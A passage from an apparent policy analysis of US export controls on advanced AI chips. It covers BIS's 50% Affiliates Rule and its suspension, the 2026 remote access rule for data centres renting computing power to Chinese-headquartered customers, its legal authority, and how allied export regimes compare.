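A and B together own half of C, which owns half of D, so they are entitled to only 25% of D's profits (50% × 50%). Kharon describes the rule's arithmetic as "resetting" at each level, so if D owned half of another company, E, and E owned half of F, the rule would cover F too, even though A and B would be entitled to only 6.25% of F's profits.

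The reset makes some sense because whoever runs C casts all of C's votes in D. If A and B can tell C what to do, they have half of D's votes, even though multiplying the stakes gives them only a quarter of the profits. The weak point in BIS's example is the assumption that A and B can direct C, because they may be rivals, and even together they have only half of C's votes.

When a company's owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to it. Supplying owner A with anything subject to the EAR requires a licence, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. Supplying owner B requires a licence only for items on BIS's control list, and BIS decides case by case. If A owns 35% of company C and B owns 15%, A's restrictions apply to C, and BIS says they would even if the shares were reversed.

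If A then sells one percentage point of C and keeps 34%, the listed owners hold 34% + 15% = 49%, and C is no longer covered. D is no longer covered either, because C is no longer a restricted company. A and B's combined share of D's profits falls only from 25% to 24.5%.

A could sell to a company in its own group. The Affiliates Rule applies to the subsidiaries of listed companies but not to their parents, as Kharon notes. If A has an unlisted parent, the parent could buy the percentage point that A needs to sell, or all of A's shares in C, and the group would still own as much of C as before. If the parent were in Shenzhen and held a majority, this would achieve little for advanced chips, because the headquarters rule would cover C anyway. It could work for the many other products that the Entity List restricts.

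The 50% threshold also doesn't account for control. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that board seats and management rights don't count towards it. The rule therefore wouldn't cover control through a VIE-style contract, or the Irish leasing business with its 40% Shenzhen shareholder, even if that shareholder were on the Entity List.

The rule applies only to foreign companies, so a listed company's Delaware subsidiary does not take on its parent's restrictions. This is consistent with the treatment of sales within the United States, which generally face no ownership test.

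### Red Flag 29

In the Federal Register, BIS tried to cover some of the cases the 50% line misses by telling suppliers to treat a listed party's significant minority stake in a company, or an overlap between the two boards, as a red flag. A supplier that finds one must check whether the goods are meant for the listed party. If it's satisfied that they aren't, the red flag alone doesn't create a licence requirement.

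Red Flag 29, which BIS added to its guidance for exporters, is stricter. A supplier that knows a foreign company has at least one listed owner must find out what percentage of the company listed owners hold. If it can't, it needs whatever licence it would need to sell to the listed owner, unless an exception applies. The licence application must name the listed owners and explain how the supplier tried to establish the percentage and why it failed. If BIS works out that the figure is below 50%, it returns the application with a note that no licence is necessary.

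Suppose the Irish leasing company has a listed Chinese shareholder and refuses to say how large that shareholder's stake is. The supplier has to treat the company as restricted, whether the stake is 5% or 95%. A company that proves the stake is 49% is therefore better off than one that hides a stake of 5%, which gives honest companies a good reason to disclose their ownership.

The restrictions carry strict liability, so a supplier that sells to a company half-owned by a listed party breaks the rule even if it didn't know about that owner. BIS considers the supplier's ignorance only when it works out the penalty.

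### What the 50% test adds for chips

For advanced chips, the headquarters rule already covers much of what the Affiliates Rule would. If BIS had listed the Shenzhen company in the Rotterdam example, its wholly owned Irish subsidiary would fall under both rules, and a supplier would need a licence for H100s under either one. If the Shenzhen company were unlisted, as most Chinese companies are, only the headquarters rule would apply.

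The Affiliates Rule matters more where the headquarters rule doesn't clearly apply. BIS has listed companies in many countries outside Country Group D:5, and the headquarters rule doesn't cover their subsidiaries. It also doesn't clearly cover a company like C, whose two listed shareholders together reach 50% but might not each count as a parent.

A data centre also needs ordinary processors, network switches and cooling equipment, some of which is subject to the EAR but too ordinary to fall under the chip rules. The Irish subsidiary of a Shenzhen company that is not on the Entity List can generally buy such equipment without a licence. If the parent were on the list with a licence requirement for everything subject to the EAR, the Affiliates Rule would extend that requirement to the subsidiary, which might then have trouble running the chips it already had.

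### Six weeks in force

None of this applies at the moment. The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but BIS suspended it on 10 November as part of a trade deal with China. In return, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Egan, Fisch and colleagues point out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the suspension covers the subsidiaries of every listed company, including Russian ones.

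The rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries had little effect in allied countries, even during its six weeks in force. BIS had issued a temporary general licence, a blanket permission that nobody has to apply for, for sales to unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies in Country Groups A:5 and A:6. Those groups include all 18 allies named earlier. The licence also covered joint ventures with American or allied partners in most other countries. It was due to expire on 28 November or 1 December (BIS's text gives both dates), which worried companies such as Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a listed Chinese parent, but the suspension came first. So the rule has apparently never required a supplier to get an individual licence for a sale to an allied country. The general licence did not override the headquarters rule, so Chinese-owned companies in allied countries still needed permission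 to buy advanced chips.

BIS planned to bring the rule back on 10 November 2026. In September the two governments extended their truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026), and BIS extended the suspension to match. It published the notice in the Federal Register on 9 November, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports. BIS did not revise the rule or consider public comments on it. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return when the suspension ends.

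Until then, the "legally distinct" standard applies again (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). A supplier may sell to a listed company's separate subsidiary if no other rule forbids it, but can't use the subsidiary as a go-between to supply the listed company. Kharon quotes BIS's warning that a violation is likely if the subsidiary acts as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for its listed parent.

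Lawyers disagree about whether Red Flag 29 still applies during the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says exporters must still establish the ownership percentage. Egan and colleagues describe the suspension as covering every change the rule made to the EAR. Their reading seems stronger, because BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) includes Part 732, which contains Red Flag 29, among the affected parts. A supplier that knows about a listed shareholder would still be unwise to ignore that fact.

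### Thresholds in other laws

BIS copied its 50% test from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US financial sanctions. OFAC freezes the property of sanctioned people and companies, and of any company in which they together own 50% or more. Both agencies add up separate stakes and consider ownership but not control.

EU and UK sanctions rules consider both ownership and control. The EU's guidance treats a company as owned by sanctioned people if they hold 50% or more of it, and separately considers whether they control it, for instance by appointing most of the board. The UK's 2019 Russia sanctions regulations set the ownership threshold at *more than* 50%. They also cover a company if it is reasonable to expect that a sanctioned person could, by any means, have its affairs run as they wish. The British authorities don't normally add up the stakes of different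 owners unless those owners act together.

The US Department of Energy used a much lower figure in its 2024 guidance on which battery makers are too close to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to benefit from certain subsidies. A company is too close if one of those governments holds at least 25% of its shares, votes or board seats, so a quarter of the board seats is enough even without any shares.

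The table applies these tests to company C, assuming that A and B are the kind of owner each test is about.

| Test | What counts | A has 35%, B has 15% | A has 34%, B has 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule (suspended) | 50% or more, added together | Covered | Not covered |
| US Treasury sanctions | 50% or more, added together | Covered | Not covered |
| EU sanctions | 50% or more, added together, or control | Covered | Covered only through control |
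| UK sanctions | More than 50%, or control | Covered only through control | Covered only through control |
| US Energy Department guidance | 25% of shares, votes or board seats | Covered | Covered |
| US headquarters rule | Head office of the company or its ultimate parent | Depends on whether A or B is a parent | Depends on whether A or B is a parent |

The sale of one percentage point changes the result under three of the six tests. It makes no difference under the headquarters rule, because A has about as much influence over C with 34% as with 35%.

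### A fixed line or a test of control?

BIS defended the 50% threshold mainly on practical grounds. Exporters already have to check ownership under OFAC's 50% rule and can buy the data they need, so a different threshold would have meant more work for them. A committee of officials can still list a company that falls below the threshold or exempt a harmless one above it. BIS also invited comments on whether to lower the threshold.

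A test based on ownership percentages is also arguably fairer to suppliers than one based on control. Under strict liability, a supplier can break the law through an honest mistake about a customer's parent company, so it needs a test it can apply before it ships. A share register may be out of date or hard to obtain, but it does at least contain percentages. An outsider may be unable to find any record of a private agreement about who appoints the directors.

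British sanctions cases show that a control test can still be uncertain after businesses have applied it for years. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal suggested that President Putin, who is under UK sanctions, could be deemed to control everything in Russia. Taken literally, that would have extended the sanctions to every Russian company. A few weeks later, a High Court judge held in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil* (2023) that the test covered influence a person already has, not influence they could acquire. Two days after that judgment, the government issued guidance saying it did not presume that a leader controls a private company just because the company is based in the leader's country.

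The argument for a control test is that BIS wants to prevent diversion, which means sending goods, or the use of them, to a company that shouldn't have them. Someone who runs a data centre can do that without owning any shares, while a shareholder with half the profits but no say in the business may not be able to. Companies can also keep ownership stakes just below any fixed threshold, so if it were lowered to 25%, they could hold 24%.

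Which argument is stronger probably depends on the product. The Entity List can restrict almost anything subject to the EAR, including cheap, ordinary parts, and a company that ships thousands of orders a week can't investigate who controls every customer. But advanced AI chips have few important buyers, a single rack of B200s costs millions of dollars, and the supplier often spends months planning the installation with the customer. That supplier can reasonably ask who appoints the customer's directors and who has signed contracts with whom. It could still miss a secret agreement, so a control test would work better with the "knowledge" standard in § 744.23 than with strict liability.

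## What if the foreign company rents the computing power instead of owning it?

If the Shenzhen company sold its Irish leasing business and rented the 1,000 H100s in Rotterdam instead, a test of who owns or controls the buyer would not cover it. Until November 2026, companies widely believed that renting chips this way was legal.

### Why renting fell outside the rules

The EAR apply to items, meaning goods, software and technology, and a person who rents a chip receives none of them. The customer sends a program and data to the data centre, the chip does the calculations, and the customer gets the results. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's reason, as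 quoted by WilmerHale, was that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

BIS first gave this advice more than a decade before it controlled AI chips. Once the controls existed, a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy an H100 could apparently still rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review asks why anyone would smuggle chips into China when companies there could legally use the computing power remotely.

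BIS limited remote access in some cases before it had a general rule. Its January 2026 policy on selling certain chips to China required the recipient to screen its customers and keep out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). But BIS could impose these conditions only because the sales needed a licence, and a sale to a European-owned data centre in Malaysia normally did not need one.

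### A threshold of 12 million TPP

BIS (2026) announced the remote access rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. It is an *interim final rule*, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

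The main provision is § 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it has "knowledge" that the data centre gives, or will give, covered customers access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A *covered customer* is a company that has its head office in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or that has a covered parent. No licence exceptions are available, but officials will consider applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that the Shenzhen company would face if it tried to buy the same chips.

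An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96.

A data centre can therefore let covered customers use 757 H100s without a licence, and the 758th takes it 656 points over the threshold. National Law Review gives the equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit (approximate) | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
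| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. It is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let each buyer import every year without a licence. The comparison is inexact because the Diffusion Rule figure counted chips shipped to a buyer, while § 744.24 counts chips that covered customers can use.

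The size of the data centre doesn't determine whether § 744.24 applies. If the Shenzhen company rented 700 of the Rotterdam chips and the French hospital group rented the other 300, covered customers would have access to about 11.1 million TPP (700 × 15,832), so § 744.24 would not apply.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold also doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. Under a literal reading, a customer could run 757 H100s all year, for about 6.6 million chip-hours, without triggering the requirement, while a customer that rented 758 for an afternoon would trigger it with only a few thousand chip-hours.

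It is less clear whether a data centre has to add together the computing power that its covered customers rent. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in Rotterdam. Each has about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not clearly resolve this. BIS does not settle the question in its introduction to the rule, where it refers to access by "companies" in one place and by "an entity" in another. A cautious operator would use the combined total.

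### Linked data centres

A customer could try to stay under the threshold by dividing its computing among several buildings, so BIS counts *linked data centres* together. These are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a physical or digital network, so that they work as one facility.

Suppose the British cloud company lets the Shenzhen company use 400 H100s in Rotterdam and another 400 in Marseille. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, for a total of 12.7 million. If the cloud company runs the sites as one pool and moves work between them, the total counts and § 744.24 applies. It probably doesn't apply if the sites have the same owner but operate separately. Many cloud companies link their sites so that a service keeps running when one building loses power. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing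 that serves covered customers from the rest.

The definition looks weaker against a customer that spreads its work among unrelated suppliers. The Shenzhen company could rent 700 H100s from each of five cloud companies, for a total of 3,500 chips, or about 55 million TPP. None of the five would exceed the threshold alone, and rival companies don't normally balance workloads with one another. BIS might argue that the customer had linked the sites itself if it ran a single training job across all of them. But a chip supplier could hardly have "knowledge" of this unless it knew about the other four contracts. The customer would also find it difficult to train one model across five distant sites, though it could easily run copies of a finished model at each.

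### When the customers change after delivery

Data centres change customers more often than they change chips. Suppose an operator in Marseille bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for European customers, and in March 2027 agrees to let a Chinese company use 800 of them. BIS treats the new use as a transfer (in-country), so the operator needs a licence even though the chips stay in the same racks. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips at the time, including a company that took no part in the original purchase.

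Many operators abroad have never dealt with BIS, so suppliers have to warn them. Jones Day explains that a supplier that ships these chips without a licence must notify the recipient that anyone who gives covered customers more than 12 million TPP must first get a licence from BIS. An operator can't avoid the requirement by using foreign-made servers. The EAR normally exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but a company that knows about the prohibited use can't rely on that exemption.

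BIS can also require a licence by writing to a company directly. WilmerHale describes a new provision that allows BIS to tell individual companies they need a licence to send specified items to particular people or places.

### The customer's customer

Section 744.24 covers indirect access as well as direct, so the Shenzhen company would gain nothing by renting through a reseller in Singapore. BIS goes further in the preamble, the explanation that it publishes with a rule. Holland & Knight quote a passage about customers that have no covered parent themselves. Their use counts if they are training an AI model for a covered company, taking part in the training of one, or "providing" models to such a company. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.)

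Suppose a French-owned AI developer rents all 1,000 H100s in Rotterdam, and a carmaker in Shanghai pays the developer to train a self-driving model. The carmaker benefits from the chips without logging in to them, so BIS has a good reason to count this as access.

The word "providing" is much broader. If the French developer trains a general-purpose model for itself and later sells the carmaker a subscription, it has arguably provided a model to a covered company. Read literally, the passage could affect any European AI developer that has enough rented chips and a single Chinese subscriber. It is also unclear whether the threshold would count all the chips that trained the model or only the few that run it for the carmaker. BIS may not have intended this result, and it put the passage in the preamble, which carries less legal weight than the regulation itself. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer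 expects that data centres and their customers may have to rewrite contracts to find out who is using the models.

### The exception for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use AI to choose which products or posts to show each user. BIS exempted these *commercial recommender systems* because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese-owned shopping site can rent any number of H100s in Rotterdam to recommend shoes to European customers, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

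The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. Legal 500 adds that the exception does not cover systems that include generative models, which produce new text or images. If the shopping site ran a chatbot on the same chips at night, the site would no longer qualify.

An H100 can run a recommender system or train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole machines often doesn't inspect what its customers run on them. It might therefore have trouble telling the two uses apart, and the report to BIS may be only as reliable as what the customer has told the operator.

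### The deadline for existing customers

BIS made no permanent exemption for contracts signed before the rule. A data centre that was already giving covered customers a "significant volume" of computing power must get a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the data centre must have the licence by that date, not just have applied for it. The EAR give officials up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, so a data centre that applied on the first day could still be waiting at the deadline.

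The legal basis for the deadline is odd. A Dutch data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 isn't exporting anything, and since its use of the chips hasn't changed, it doesn't seem to be making a transfer either. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the new licences would lift. This may explain why BIS threatens data centres that miss the deadline with "future export restrictions" rather than fines. An operator that buys new chips every year or two would still have to take that threat seriously.

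BIS also left "significant volume" undefined. WilmerHale thinks that it probably means the same 12 million TPP.

### What a supplier has to find out

A server maker usually knows the data centre it sells to, but it may know nothing about the data centre's several hundred customers. Because § 744.24 depends on "knowledge", that ignorance could have been a complete defence. BIS largely removed this defence in a note to the section. Before shipping, the supplier must get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and must be able to give that information to BIS.

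If the data centre's operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". Suppose the Rotterdam operator replies that its contracts are confidential. Unless the supplier resolves the doubt before it ships, it is in much the same legal position as if the operator had admitted that covered customers would exceed the threshold. An independent auditor's report that gives the total TPP without naming anyone might resolve the doubt.

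The presumption seems harsh, but without it suppliers would have been safest selling to data centres that told them nothing. It is less effective against data centres that lie. If a data centre gives a supplier a complete and plausible but false account of its customers, the supplier has probably done what BIS expects, and the data centre would be to blame.

These checks are broader than the wording of the licence requirement, which refers only to a company's head office and its ultimate parent. But Jones Day describes the requirement itself as covering companies that individuals in these countries own or control. On that reading, a Dutch company owned by the businesswoman in Shanghai would be a covered customer. Few suppliers are likely to rely on the narrower reading to ship a rack that costs millions of dollars.

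### Five countries that need a licence anyway

BIS added a separate licence requirement in § 742.6 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The requirement applies whatever the chips are for, so a Malaysian-owned hospital that wants H100s to read X-rays needs a licence even if no Chinese company will ever use them.

Officials review these applications case by case. According to National Law Review, they consider US security and foreign policy, the quality of the country's own export controls, and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The hospital's chances therefore depend partly on the record of the Malaysian government.

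The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. BIS did not limit that warning to the five countries, so in principle the warning applies to the Netherlands as much as to Malaysia.

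The five-country requirement does not apply if the "ultimate consignee or end user" is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent that is. The word "or" may matter where several companies share a building. For example, an American-owned operator in Malaysia might take delivery of servers that a Malaysian cloud company will use. If the operator is the ultimate consignee, the shipment seems to qualify, even though the cloud company would have needed a licence to receive the servers itself.

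In return, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report under § 743.10, due on the first business day of the following month. The report lists everyone in the transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. From these reports and licence applications, BIS should learn about nearly every lawful shipment of advanced chips to the five countries, along with the recipient's parent company. BIS gets no such report when chips go from Taiwan to France without a licence.

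American ownership does not exempt a data centre from § 744.24. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia could receive 10,000 H100s under the exclusion, but it would need a licence to let a Chinese company use 758 of them.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items but does not mention renting. Congress has been considering a bill that would cover it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would "provide for control of remote access of items" under the 2018 Act, so BIS could require licences for remote access itself and punish violations. One condition in the bill, noted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), is that the use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

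The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version the month before. The House bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). FDD Action, an advocacy group, was still pressing for the bill in June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

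Congress could also act through the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in both parties to attach chip controls to it. One proposal, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

WilmerHale objects mainly that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, and then issued the rule without one. The bill's sponsors also seem to have thought the law needed changing. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) states that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access". The November rule also conflicts with the 2009 advice, at least if BIS is now regulating the sale of computing capacity as such.

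BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which is most convincing for new shipments. BIS has long restricted ordinary goods when the supplier knows the buyer will put them to a dangerous use. If it requires a licence to send a machine tool to a missile factory, it is regulating the shipment of the tool, not the making of missiles. Similarly, § 744.24 requires a licence to ship a chip to a data centre that will use it for a purpose BIS wants to prevent. The 2009 advice concerned what passes between a data centre and its customer, so it doesn't obviously protect the company that sold the data centre its chips.

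BIS has a weaker case for chips that are already installed, because nobody ships anything. It has to argue that taking on a new customer changes the chips' end use or end user and is therefore a transfer. The Marseille operator can reply that it rented out computing power before it signed its Chinese customer and still does, so the end use is the same. BIS would presumably answer that the customer is a new end user of the chips. That answer is hard to reconcile with its old position that a cloud customer receives no item.

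A court may not settle this soon. Congress exempted BIS's work under the 2018 Act from the usual procedure for challenging a regulation, so the question is most likely to come up when BIS tries to penalise someone. Judges would probably give little weight to a bill that Congress didn't pass. But since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. BIS would probably win a case about a new shipment to a data centre with large Chinese customers, but could well lose one about chips that a data centre already had.

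The Remote Access Security Act would matter even if BIS won both. According to Latham & Watkins, the bill would give BIS authority over remote access to items in the United States. The November rule doesn't apply there, so a Shenzhen company can still rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without an export licence.

### Was renting already illegal?

The other legal dispute is about BIS's claim, in the preamble, that the headquarters rule has covered some renting since 2023. BIS considers chips to be "for" a company if it is the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, meaning that it uses more than 50% of the total computing power. BIS advised anyone who had violated the requirement under this reading to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

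The 50% test and the 12 million threshold give different results. The table shows the result of each for data centres that are owned by European companies and contain only H100s.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s a Chinese company rents | Above 12 million TPP (§ 744.24)? | More than 50% (BIS's reading of § 744.23)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 600 | 400 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
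| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |

The 50% test appears to have no minimum, so it could apply to a data centre with 16 H100s if a Chinese company rented nine of them. A Chinese company that wanted to stay below both limits would do best as a small customer of a large data centre.

BIS bases its reading on the word "for", which is broader than "to". Suppose a Malaysian company signed a contract in 2024 to rent an entire data centre to one Chinese company, and then ordered the chips. In ordinary English, the Malaysian company bought the chips for that customer, and a supplier that had seen the contract would have known this.

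The lawyers' objections are mostly about what BIS has done and said. When it published the 2023 rule, BIS asked the public how it should deal with companies that rent out computing power, which suggests it didn't think the rule already dealt with them. It left its 2009 advice in place. In 2025 it promised not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, including the parts that would have limited renting to Chinese companies. As late as January 2026, Crowell & Moring wrote that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. It is also hard to derive the 50% figure from the words "for an entity".

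BIS's reading is plausible for a data centre built for a single Chinese customer, but much less plausible as a general 50% rule for everything shipped since 2023. American courts sometimes reject a penalty when the agency had not given fair notice of how it read its own rule, and a supplier that had relied on the 2009 advice would have a good argument that it lacked such notice.

That makes it hard for suppliers to decide whether to report themselves. A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, and BIS generally has five years to bring a case, so sales from late 2023 will remain at risk until late 2028. A supplier that reports itself can expect a lighter penalty, but it may be confessing to something that a court would have found legal.

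BIS's May 2026 guidance makes an allowance for "bona fide" operators, but Crowell & Moring notes that it covers only those "engaged in activities consistent with the EAR". If a data centre's main customer has been Chinese since 2024, BIS could now argue that its activities were never consistent with the EAR and that the allowance doesn't cover its operator.

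## Do allied countries' own export controls look at who owns a data centre?

A Dutch operator that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company may need a licence from BIS, but it doesn't need one from the Dutch government. The Netherlands does control exports of these chips, but its export officials have no reason to ask who owns or uses them until somebody tries to take them out of the EU.

The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Singapore and Malaysia also restrict what leaves their territory, and none of them appears to have an equivalent of the American headquarters rule.

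### What the European and British lists cover

The EU controls *dual-use items*, which have both civilian and military uses, under Regulation 2021/821. Every member state uses the same list, but national authorities issue the licences. The European Commission added AI chips to the list in November 2025 through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). Entry 3A501.a.16 covers any chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more, and entry 4A507 covers computers that contain one. The EU calculates TPP much as BIS does, so an H100, with a TPP of 15,832, is far above the threshold.

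BIS's category for the most powerful chips includes some older chips that the EU's 2025 entry did not. One is Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. It performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 4,992, and BIS's category starts at 4,800. The EU updated its list again on 20 November 2026, a day after the American remote access rule took effect. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), the update added more integrated circuits under 3A501. AEB, which sells export software, doesn't name them, so the A100 may now be on the list.

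Some European governments had acted earlier on their own. Finland's national list, in Edilex's *Kansallinen valvontaluettelo* (2024), covered AI chips with a TPP of at least 6,000, but only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Britain's 2024 list, in *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, had the same two conditions. BIS had dropped its own 600-gigabyte test in October 2023, after Nvidia slowed the links on an H100 and sold it to China as the H800. The Finnish and British lists therefore seem to have left out the H800, which the United States had already decided to control.

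In 2025 Britain revised its control list entry to target the chips "most suitable for AI training" (Export Control Joint Unit, *NTE 2025/06*, 2025). That December it replaced the entry with the EU's. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) explains that EU controls apply directly in Northern Ireland, so a separate British list meant two sets of rules within the UK.

None of these entries mentions the buyer's owner. The British text of 2024 banned unlicensed exports "to any destination", which covers a sale to a Norwegian university as well as one to a Chinese company. Officials can consider the buyer when they decide whether to grant a licence, but that decision arises only if there is an export.

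### No export, nothing to license

Suppose the Irish leasing company with the parent in Shenzhen buys 1,000 H100s for the data centre in Rotterdam. Under EU law, the chips' history might go like this:

- *The chips arrive from Taiwan.* The EU regulation controls exports, so the arrival needs no licence.
- *The Irish company pays for them.* Both the company and the chips are in the EU, and the Shenzhen parent makes no difference.
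- *Half of them move to Marseille.* A move between member states needs a licence only for a short list of especially sensitive items, which doesn't include AI chips, or in some cases where the operator knows that the goods will go on to a country outside the EU.
- *A developer in Beijing rents them over the internet.* The chips stay where they are.
- *The Irish company sends them to Dubai.* This is an export, and it needs a licence.

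The Dutch authorities gain power over the chips only at the last step, which a data centre working as intended never reaches. A recital to the European Commission's 2025 regulation lists the events that trigger EU control: export, transit through the EU, and delivery to a third country through a broker in the EU. A company can buy, own, install and rent out chips for years without any of these happening.

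BIS claims jurisdiction over chips that are already abroad. It can require a licence when a chip changes hands within the Netherlands, because American law treats that as a "transfer (in-country)". EU law has no equivalent for chips within the EU. In this respect it roughly matches how the United States treats its own territory, since US export rules don't cover domestic sales to Chinese-owned companies.

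A legislature could fill the gap by requiring a licence to buy AI chips within the country, as many countries do for explosives. Because such a law would regulate domestic sales, an export ministry would probably need new powers to run it. For now, a government that objects to a data centre's owner has to rely on other laws, mainly those on foreign investment.

The country that exports the chips has a better opportunity to check who owns the data centre. Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips and many of the servers that contain them, so a shipment to Rotterdam is an export under Taiwanese law. Taiwan also keeps a list of companies that exporters need a permit to supply. In June 2025 it added Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and several of their foreign subsidiaries. The permit requirement would apply to the Irish company if it were on the list. Otherwise, a Taiwanese exporter would treat it as an ordinary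 Irish customer with a Dutch delivery address.

### Two partial exceptions

Most allied regimes have a *catch-all* control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or has been told that they are meant for certain uses, such as chemical weapons or the military of an embargoed country. Some governments go further. The Flemish and Walloon regions of Belgium also require a licence if the exporter only has grounds for suspecting such a use, according to a European Commission (2026) notice on national measures. A buyer's Chinese parent company could contribute to that suspicion. But the control applies only to exports, so it doesn't apply when a Chinese-owned company in Antwerp buys chips for a data centre in the same city.

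The EU regulation also covers *technical assistance*, a term that includes "any other technical service". If a Dutch operator knew that a customer in an embargoed country was using its chips to design missiles, officials might argue that the operator was providing technical assistance and needed permission. That argument is untested for rented computing, and it wouldn't apply to a customer that trains a chatbot.

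The other exception concerns technology, meaning technical knowledge such as designs and manufacturing instructions. Knowledge can leave a country in somebody's head, so a few allies control who receives it at home:

- *Japan* has since 2022 required permission to share listed technology with some residents who are under strong foreign influence, for example because they also work for a foreign government.
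- *South Korea* controls transfers of listed technology from its own nationals to foreigners, including transfers inside the country.
- *Australia* made it an offence in 2024 to supply listed technology to certain foreign persons within Australia without a permit.

Of these rules, Japan's comes closest to covering domestic recipients based on who controls them. But it applies to individuals, so it doesn't cover a subsidiary. South Korea and Australia decide whether a company is foreign mainly by where it was incorporated. A Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in Sydney is Australian for this purpose, even if the parent owns every share. All three rules cover technology rather than goods, so they wouldn't apply to the purchase of a server anyway.

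### Eight regimes compared

The table applies the same four questions to each regime.

| Regime | Does it list AI chips? | What does control depend on? | Does it cover a domestic buyer with a foreign parent? | Does it cover rented computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, from a TPP of 6,000 | Destination outside the EU; end use for unlisted items | No | No, except perhaps for weapons work |
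| United Kingdom | Yes, under the same entry as the EU | Destination outside the UK; end use for unlisted items | No | No, except perhaps for weapons work |
| Japan | Probably, since 2025 | Destination; end use; named end users | No | Apparently not |
| South Korea | Uncertain | Destination; end use; named end users | No | Apparently not |
| Taiwan | Uncertain, though its list follows the EU's | Destination; end use; named companies | No | Apparently not |
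| Australia | Uncertain | Destination; end use | No | Apparently not |
| Singapore | Uncertain, though its list follows the EU's | Destination, including goods in transit; end use | No | Apparently not |
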